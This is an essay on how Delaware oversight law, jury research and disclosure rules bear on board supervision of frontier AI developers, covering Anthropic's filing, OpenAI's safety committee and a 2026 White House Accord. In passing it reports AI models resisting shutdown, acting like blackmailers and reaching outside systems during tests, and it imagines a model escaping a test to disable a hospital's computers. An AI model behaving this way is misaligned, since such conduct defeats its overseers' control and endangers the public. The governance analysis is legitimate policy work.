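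Public silence also does little to protect a board from an oversight claim. A general extinction estimate is a poor red flag, so a lawyer worried only about Delaware could let the chief executive keep giving one, but would worry far more about a written internal warning that a filter had let through 40 of 200 dangerous requests. The chilling argument is therefore most convincing for specific internal warnings about problems that are expensive to fix. Frontier developers have at least one problem that nobody knows how to fix, the alignment of superintelligence. If a study confirmed that a planned system had this problem, the board could be left with no way to address the warning except to stop.

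### Viscusi's mock jurors

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether juries punish a company for having studied a danger. Each of 489 people eligible for jury service read one version of a case about a fatal car defect. The maker could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning the electrical system for $40 million, or $4 million per life. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. The participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

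Viscusi ran a follow-up study with 206 more people and described it in *Punitive Damages* (2002). His *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) reports the results of both studies.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis that valued a life at $800,000, the amount of compensation | About the same | $3.5 million |
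| An analysis that valued a life at $3 million, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: an analysis, plus an account of how similar studies had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

At $3 million a life, saving ten lives was worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the redesign. The company had followed the government's own method in deciding against the redesign, yet participants gave it the largest penalty. Viscusi suspects that they treated the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it to send a message.

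The same results show that skipping the analysis reduced the size of the award against a company but hardly changed the chance of one. Of the participants who read about the company with no analysis, 85% still wanted to punish it. A company that had done the analysis and explained why such studies are useful did at least as well as the one that had skipped it.

The comparison is also flawed because the company with no analysis believed the risk was insignificant, while a company with one had weighed expected deaths against money. Participants may have been punishing the decision to accept those deaths rather than the decision to study them. The psychologist MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted Viscusi's findings for the sake of argument but thought they might reflect "a more fundamental clash of values" and not just a bias. He doubted that hindsight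 bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened, could explain them, because participants knew about the accident in every version. He also warned that such simulations can show that an effect exists but not how large it would be in a real trial.

Viscusi's participants decided alone, unlike jurors in a trial. MacCoun thought that deliberating in a group might reduce hindsight bias. However, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson reviews a book that reports some twenty mock-jury experiments and summarises its finding that deliberation made punitive awards both larger and more erratic.

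Delaware judges decide oversight claims without a jury, so the experiment is better evidence about suits by injured people than about suits by stockholders. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2001), state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did and were less inclined to demand zero risk from companies. MacCoun cited Richard Lempert's re-examination of related data, which found judges and jurors about equally prone to hindsight bias. Judges may also distrust new technology. Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports an experiment in which 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one for an identical accident. The judges in these experiments did not assess whether directors had acted in bad faith, and nobody appears to have repeated Viscusi's experiment with an AI company as the defendant.

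### What General Motors told its staff not to write

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after a fuel-tank fire burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs' main exhibit was a 1973 memo in which an engineer, Edward Ivey, calculated that preventing such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per car.

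This case is an awkward example for the chilling argument, which often relies on it. Ivey had valued a life at only $200,000. Viscusi recalculates the benefit of moving the tank with the $7 million that economists were using by the time of the trial and gets $77 a car, nine times the cost. The jurors were therefore punishing a poor analysis that had led to a bad decision, which did not require hostility to analysis itself. The trial judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

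At some point General Motors told its staff in a confidential memo to keep "judgment words" out of reports, such as "safety", "defect", "catastrophic", "apocalyptic" and "you're toast". Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits is a reasonable explanation for the company's habits, but he concedes that nobody has established the link.

The habits had deadly consequences. Some of the company's cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the power and could disable the airbags. Staff classified this as a "convenience" problem. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, and it did not begin one until 2014. By January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had approved claims for 50 deaths.

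The vocabulary rules also failed as legal protection. They became an exhibit to the company's settlement with the safety regulator, where they looked worse than most of the words they banned. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) lists cost-benefit analysis among the factors that make jurors less sympathetic to a manufacturer, but it also lists secrecy and overstated claims of safety.

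### Protecting apologies, audits and repairs

If fear of liability keeps people quiet, protecting what they say should make them speak more openly. American law has tried this in several fields, and medicine has the best data. Doctors worry that a jury will treat an apology as an admission of fault. By 2019, 38 states and the District of Columbia had passed apology laws, which keep some apologies out of court, according to a government summary of *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019). Most of these laws protect expressions of sympathy ("I'm so sorry for your loss") but not admissions of fault ("I should have checked").

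McMichael and colleagues found that the laws made no substantial difference to surgeons' chance of facing a claim or to the average payment. For other doctors, both went up. A surgeon's patient usually knows that something went wrong, but another doctor's patient may first learn of it from the apology, and can act on that knowledge even if the apology is kept out of the trial. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2020) found that insurance premiums rose by 10% to 16%, including for surgeons. Obstetricians paid about $7,200 more a year.

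Both studies measured the cost of lawsuits, not how often doctors apologised. The extra claims hint that the laws did get some doctors to talk, since a law that changed nobody's behaviour would have given patients no new reason to sue. An AI company should expect something similar, because even if a statute kept Evan Hubinger's post about the missing alignment plan out of evidence, plaintiffs could still read it and ask for the documents behind it.

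Research on pollution measures disclosure more directly. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them.

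In federal court, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective or the maker careless. Lawmakers wanted to avoid discouraging repairs, but there is little evidence that the rule leads to more of them. Companies have good reason to fix a known flaw anyway, because leaving it risks a second, much worse lawsuit. Viscusi's participants all read that the carmaker had later changed its design, which a judge would often have kept from a real jury. This cannot explain the differences between his groups, but it may have raised every group's awards.

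### Anthropic's language before and after its filing

Anthropic is the best test of whether legal exposure changes what an AI company says, because its leaders spoke bluntly about AI's dangers for years before the company had to describe them in a securities filing. The table compares their earlier statements with the S-1 of October 2026.

| Subject | Before the filing | In the S-1 | S-1 quoted or described by |
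|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Amodei: 25% that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger: more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade | "Concerns have been raised" that advanced AI could pose existential risks. The sentence has no figure | ABC News |
| Control of future systems | Hubinger: "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" | Capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures | Mills |
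| Speed | Amodei: "We must slow the pace" | Success depends largely on developing the best frontier models | Mills |
| Models that already exist | Hubinger: most are "pretty well aligned" | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown | Mills |

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot" because Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mills calls it unusually candid and notes that its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. They are judging different things, since the filing covers a great many dangers but is less blunt than Anthropic's own people about the worst one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains instead that the filing contains little about the risks to people other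 than investors.

The filing describes existing models more harshly than Hubinger did. The muting affects forecasts but has little effect on reports of things that have already happened.

Securities law would produce this pattern. Companies are supposed to use risk factors to warn investors how they might lose money, and that purpose explains much of what Chakravorti dislikes. Investors can sue over a misleading statement or a material omission, so lawyers include every danger they can think of. They have little reason to print a 25% estimate that nobody can verify. But they cannot describe a past event as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had described the misuse of users' data as hypothetical after it had happened. Anthropic accordingly wrote that people "have been and may in the future again" get around its safeguards.

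A lawyer trying to protect directors from an oversight claim would want to keep specific warnings away from them and would care much less about vague ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does nearly the opposite. It puts break-ins, attempts to resist shutdown and failing safeguards into a document that every director signed, and it softens the extinction estimate, which would hardly have hurt the directors. Advice from securities counsel is therefore the better explanation, although this is an inference from the text. The S-1's cover lists lawyers from Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields, but their advice is confidential. Commercial motives would also fit, as would the difficulty of writing one sentence that a whole board could sign.

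The drafting history of Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't suggest that lawyers removed the subject of catastrophe. The extinction warning was already in an early draft that Reuters saw in September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026), and it was still there in October. State of AI had predicted in September that Anthropic would translate catastrophic risk into talk of regulation, reputation and liability. It also pointed out that either choice was dangerous, since blunt wording would give plaintiffs a signed concession and the company's own head of alignment science would contradict anything milder. Other developers may now use similar wording, and Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the warning as a precedent for their listings.

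Anthropic's people meanwhile kept talking publicly about AI's dangers. The company had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft registration statement. That announcement, an example of speech controlled by counsel, is a few dry sentences published under a securities rule that limits what a company may say about a planned offering. Hubinger's post and Amodei's first essay on slowing down both came three months later, during the registration process. When Hubinger's warning made headlines, the company responded by promoting its "strongest safeguards", according to a City AM headline. Amodei again warned of the same dangers in his second essay, published in November when the S-1 was already on file.

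Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) joked that Anthropic might list its employees' freedom to post on social media as a risk factor. That freedom is fairly good evidence that legal exposure has not broadly discouraged frank talk at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about other companies, and about Anthropic's internal documents, because outsiders cannot know how many memos staff decided not to write.

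No AI company or executive, and no lawyer for either, appears to have said publicly that fear of oversight liability changed a statement about catastrophe. That doesn't prove much, because legal advice to soften a statement would be privileged and embarrassing to admit. Jacob Coxon attributed executives' milder language in the press to a desire to sound sensible. The closest thing to testimony is a 2021 warning from lawyers for Boeing's directors that directors would stop suggesting improvements, but their clients would have benefited if the judge had believed it.

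### Safe harbours and what they would cost

Viscusi proposes a legal protection, or safe harbour, for companies that analyse risks by the federal government's methods and value lives as the Department of Transportation does. If the analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could use the analysis in its defence, but a plaintiff could not introduce it. The company would lose this protection if the analysis showed that the feature was worth having and the company still left it out.

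This might work for cars, because engineers have decades of accident data. For AI it would depend on the same unmeasurable probability as Weil's punitive damages. With the figures used to illustrate his proposal, a $500 million safeguard would fail the test if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 and pass easily if by 1 in 1,000. The developer would choose the estimate and get legal protection for picking the lower one, so the rule would encourage the optimism that frank discussion is supposed to correct.

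Legislators could instead copy the apology laws and bar plaintiffs from using an executive's general statements about AI risk to prove what the company knew. Stockholders would lose little, but consumers could lose more because they could no longer use a warning about a model to show that the company's assurances about it were false. A sensible version would let plaintiffs use a warning to contradict an assurance. But executives who make both kinds of statement would still have a reason to drop one, and many would drop the warning.

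Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts in securities law in 1995, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Extending it to them might have made Anthropic's lawyers more willing to publish a probability. It would also protect a developer that predicted its safeguards would work, if the forecast came with suitable cautions. California's SB 53 is a narrower model, which exempts statements about catastrophic risk only if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

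Chakravorti wants to compel companies to issue a second prospectus that sets out the risks to the public. Companies could not choose silence, but lawyers would write this document too, and it might be as hedged as the first.

The pollution programme suggests a better policy, which would reduce the penalty for a developer that finds a dangerous flaw, reports it quickly to a regulator and fixes it. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, because a careless developer could reduce its penalty by reporting in time, but the regulator would learn about the flaw and victims could still sue. The policy should not make internal warnings inadmissible. Katherine Brewer's claim against the directors of Regions Bank depended on a draft lawsuit that had reached the Audit Committee, and a rule protecting whatever a company's own lawyers write to its board about risk might have kept that draft out of court.

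## Whether legal exposure produces documented oversight

A lawyer who fears an oversight claim would do better to make sure the board can prove what it did about the warning than to tell the chief executive to keep quiet. In the 2026 Boeing ruling, as Yim and colleagues quote it, Zurn wrote that directors who try to run a reasonable reporting system "have met their baseline duty", and that there is "a vast difference" between a flawed effort and conscious disregard. A board that receives reports and responds to them is therefore nearly immune. A board whose chief executive talks publicly about extinction has an extra reason to want that protection, because a judge would expect to find the subject in its papers.

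A March 2025 change to Delaware's corporation statute made formal records more valuable. Stockholders who inspect a company's books before suing can now usually get only formal records such as board minutes and the materials directors received. If a company kept no minutes, a court can order it to hand over their functional equivalent, which may include emails. One of the most damaging exhibits in the first Boeing case was an email from one director to another. A board with complete minutes would now have a good chance of keeping such an email out of a complaint.

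### What goes into the record

The record of oversight starts with a committee that has written responsibility for catastrophic risk. Its charter should state whether it can delay a release and whether it can question staff without their managers present. *AI in the Boardroom*, a law firm's guide by Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026), leaves each board to choose whether a committee or the full board oversees AI, but advises it to decide who will present information on AI and how often.

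Scheduled reports keep management from choosing when to bring the board bad news. Blue Bell's managers received ten listeria reports in a year and had no regular occasion to mention them to the board. If the head of safety must send the committee a report every quarter and none arrives in June, the directors know to ask for it.

Some results can't wait for the next quarter, so the board also needs thresholds that trigger an immediate report. A developer could require staff to tell the committee within 48 hours if a filter blocks fewer than 95% of test requests about pathogens, or if a model gets out of a test environment. Without a threshold, an employee has to judge whether a result is bad enough to report to the directors, perhaps while working for a manager who wants to release the model.

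After a board receives a warning, its minutes should record what it decided, why, and which alternatives it rejected. The business judgment rule protects decisions, so directors who want its protection need to make one. They should also name the person who will carry it out and set a date for that person to report back. AmerisourceBergen's directors allegedly had an outside law firm's compliance recommendations and never revisited them.

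How a record describes a danger can also matter. Stanford Law School's analysis of self-improving AI advises a company's top lawyer to present safety to the board as a compliance matter, not a business risk. The more the directors treat it as a project to improve efficiency, the closer they come to the SolarWinds case and the harder it is for a plaintiff to plead bad faith. A lawyer who cares only about protecting directors therefore has a reason to prefer the business label, although it is probably worse for getting them to take the danger seriously.

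### Three versions of the same minutes

Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer on 2 March that there is a one-in-four chance of things going very badly. The board meets on 10 March, and the company plans to release a new model in June. The company secretary could write up the meeting in any of these ways:

- **Silent minutes** cover revenue, hiring and a new data centre. They mention neither the interview nor the risk.
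- **One-line minutes** say: "The board discussed the chief executive's recent comments on AI risk."
- **Full minutes** say: "The chief executive explained that his estimate covered the whole industry. He thought the main danger from the June model was that it might help someone make a pathogen. The board will not release the model unless its filter blocks 95% of test requests. Directors considered cancelling the model and decided against it, because staff can test the filter first. The head of safety will run the test and report to the safety committee by 14 May."

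No court has ruled on minutes like these, so how a judge would read them is an inference from the decided cases.

A judge would probably infer from the silent minutes that the board never discussed the interview. That would not sustain a claim by itself, since a general estimate is a weak red flag and directors need not respond to everything their chief executive tells a journalist. The board's other papers would matter more. If the safety committee received quarterly reports on the filter, the silence on 10 March means little. But if no minutes from any meeting mention catastrophic risk, a stockholder has the beginnings of a no-system claim. The interview would then strengthen that claim, because it shows that the chief executive thought the subject important enough to raise in public.

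The one-line minutes show that the directors knew about the warning, but not that they decided anything. The defence would argue that the board paid attention, and the plaintiff would argue that it learned of a danger and did nothing. The claim would probably still fail because the warning was so vague. The word "discussed" would be far more damaging to the directors if the warning were specific. Suppose the minutes recorded that the board "discussed" a report that the filter had let through 40 of 200 requests, but recorded no decision, and the company then released the model in breach of its published safety framework. The directors would be in much the same position as those of Regions Bank.

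Lawyers already have reasons to keep minutes short. Bafus and her co-authors write that deciding what to omit takes experienced judgment, especially when a conversation touches on litigation. They also warn boards that directors may censor themselves if they know an AI note-taking tool is recording them, and that opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain the transcript.

The full minutes would probably defeat the claim, even if the model later caused a disaster because 95% was too low. The directors heard about a danger, chose a response and gave a reason, and a Delaware judge would not ask whether they chose well. But if 14 May passed without a report and the company released the model in June anyway, the same minutes would become the plaintiff's best evidence, because they would prove that the directors knew what they had to do.

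### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet have set up

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53 and three years before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The company designed the Trust's arrangements to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, directors appointed by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

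Anthropic most likely created its Long-Term Benefit Trust out of conviction about safety. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while still letting investors profit. A company that only feared oversight claims could have formed a committee and kept good minutes, without giving outsiders the power to choose most of its directors. The Trust also gives the board some legal protection, apparently as a by-product, because stockholders would find it harder to show that directors chosen by outsiders depend on the founders.

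Choosing directors is different from reviewing models, however. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety, and reads the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *The Filing*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, mentions the trustees' more relevant power to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic published some of these reports before any American statute required them, so it probably began the practice out of conviction, but SB 53 now requires such assessments.

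OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after the leaders of its long-term safety team resigned and one of them publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. Altman was a member until that September, when the committee became independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, and gained the power to delay a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt even a release that the company's own risk thresholds allowed.

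Public criticism and then pressure from state officials explain this committee better than fear of stockholders does. In 2024 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its investors held rights to a share of the profits instead of ordinary stock. The attorney general also had leverage that no stockholder has, because OpenAI could not easily have restructured over her objection.

Alphabet provides the best evidence that stockholders' suits can produce oversight at a frontier developer. Pension funds sued Alphabet's leaders, accusing them of exposing the company to liability under competition law. To settle, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The suit did not involve catastrophic risk, and governments had already taken Google to court several times under competition law. The case therefore supports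 the idea that legal exposure produces committees mainly where a company has already been accused of breaking specific laws.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business) train frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes AI chips. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

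The Accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other people's systems.
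2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories set no dates in September. On 3 December the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) describes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

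| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check how safe its models are | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

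The board's deadline is the least binding, because the companies agreed only to "aim" for a meeting. They also set no date for the auditors to finish. A committee could meet on 30 January without an audit report, and its company would not have missed any deadline.

Politics is the obvious cause of the companies' commitments, which they made at a meeting with the president after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks later the administration's AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Mark Zuckerberg also gave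 a commercial reason, saying that the companies wanted to give the public and their customers confidence in the technology (The Hitavada (2026), *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

None of these accounts mentions stockholders. The four layers nevertheless resemble what corporate lawyers have recommended to boards since *Caremark*: controls, checks on the controls, and reports to independent directors who follow up. Oversight law may therefore have shaped the form of the commitments even if it did not prompt anyone to make them. The Accord also goes further than the law, since its board committee is supposed to ensure that problems get fixed, while Delaware directors need only try in good faith to oversee the company.

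Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Breaking it would not break any law, but the Accord could still help a plaintiff prove what directors knew. Amodei and Zuckerberg both signed it and sit on their companies' boards. Suppose a company's independent committee never meets, and in 2027 one of the company's models escapes a test and shuts down a hospital's computers. A director who had signed the Accord could hardly deny knowing that the committee was supposed to watch for models that break into other people's systems.

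### The objection that paper protects only directors

Critics of oversight law object that it rewards companies for documenting oversight rather than for the results. A hypothetical example shows why a company might agree. A developer expects a 4% chance each year of an accident serious enough for stockholders to sue. Without a record of oversight, the suit has a 30% chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. A good record lowers that chance by 25 percentage points, to 5%. If a suit that survives settles for $200 million, the record saves the developer an expected $2 million a year (4% × 25% × $200 million).

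At that price, a committee costing $1 million a year is a bargain. Delaying a model for two weeks to repair its filter might cost $300 million in lost revenue, which fear of an oversight claim would not by itself justify. On these figures, the law would lead the company to create the committee but not to delay the model. The company might still delay it because an accident would be expensive or because its leaders care about the victims, but it would have those reasons without *Caremark*.

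Boeing's recent history supports the objection. Its safety committee met often, and a plane still left the factory missing four bolts. The committee may still have been useful, since nobody outside Boeing knows how many other faults the company found because of the committee's questions.

There is little direct evidence on whether oversight rulings change boards' conduct, but researchers have studied compliance programmes more broadly. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, reviewed the evidence and found little sign that internal compliance structures reduced misconduct. It argued that they might largely be window dressing that lowers a company's liability.

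Short and Toffel found in earlier work on pollution that enforcement encouraged companies to report their own violations. Their later paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied when factories kept their promises to police themselves, using American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to. The Accord lacks close monitoring, since nobody in government inspects the companies to see whether they keep it. An oversight claim can't replace inspection, because stockholders look at the records only after something has gone wrong.

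### Hughes v. Hu and the reply to the objection

Delaware courts can address the crudest cases of oversight that exists only on paper. Kandi Technologies, which made parts for electric vehicles, had an audit committee, a chief financial officer, an internal audit department, a code of ethics and an outside auditor. The auditor warned for years about irregular transactions between Kandi and people connected with it, and Kandi admitted to a material weakness in its financial reporting. In 2017, Kandi announced that about three years of its accounts needed correcting.

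In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), Vice Chancellor Laster allowed stockholders' claims against the directors to proceed. The audit committee had met only when federal securities law required it to, and its meetings were short and overlooked important subjects. According to the Stanford Law School analysis, Laster rejected "trappings of oversight" as a safe harbour. He held that a committee's chronic failures can support both branches of an oversight claim. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss and made no findings of fact.

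*Hughes* deters boards from keeping careless records, but not from keeping careful records of ineffective oversight. If Kandi's committee had met for two hours every month, asked sensible questions and recorded the answers, the stockholders would probably have lost, even if the accounts had not improved.

Convincing paperwork is hard to produce without learning something. A quarterly report on the filter requires someone to test it, and if it blocks only 80% of requests, whoever writes the report must include that figure or lie. Once the directors receive the figure, they have a specific warning, and ignoring it is much riskier than never having asked for the figure. A board that wanted protection without information would have to keep its reports vague, which would make it more like Kandi's board.

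This reply works best where a statute or a firm promise in a published framework makes the necessary response clear. Where neither does, the business judgment rule will probably protect directors who read the 80% figure, discuss it for an hour and release the model. The law therefore gives them a stronger reason to find out about the danger than to reduce it.

### Telling real oversight from paper

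The best evidence of real oversight is a decision that went against the company's commercial interests. A safety committee that approved forty out of forty releases on schedule may have been shown only safe models, or it may never refuse. A single release that the committee delayed for three weeks because a test failed would be better evidence than all forty approvals. It also matters whether the board set its thresholds before testing and kept to them. If a company lowers its threshold from 95% to 75% after scoring 80%, it is probably recording a threshold only to complete its paperwork.

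Directors also need a source of information that management does not control. In the Nvidia affair, a review cleared a customer in Singapore of helping China get restricted chips. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board’s idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door to shareholder*, asked who had carried out the review and whether they reported to independent directors or to management. The same questions apply to an AI company's outside auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the Accord leaves some of them open and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the gap is real. Kandi also had an outside auditor, but the committee did not act on the auditor's warnings.

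Naming the person who must act seems to help. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined how 708 American workplaces had tried to diversify their management over three decades. Making particular people or committees responsible did more to diversify management than training or evaluating managers. Hiring differs greatly from AI safety, but the study is a reason to take seriously board minutes that give the head of safety a task and a date.

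A committee's power also depends on what happens to directors who use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that he was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him but could not make its decision last. The attorney general's agreement supports OpenAI's current safety committee and may make its decisions harder to reverse, but outsiders will not know until the committee stops a release that the company badly wants.

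With the committee's permission, an auditor could test the reporting system by hiding, say, twenty failures in a developer's test results, each bad enough that the company's own rules require it to reach the committee within 48 hours. The system works if eighteen arrive in time, but if only three do, the company has little oversight beyond a charter and scheduled meetings. The directors would also have a written score that they would have to act on.
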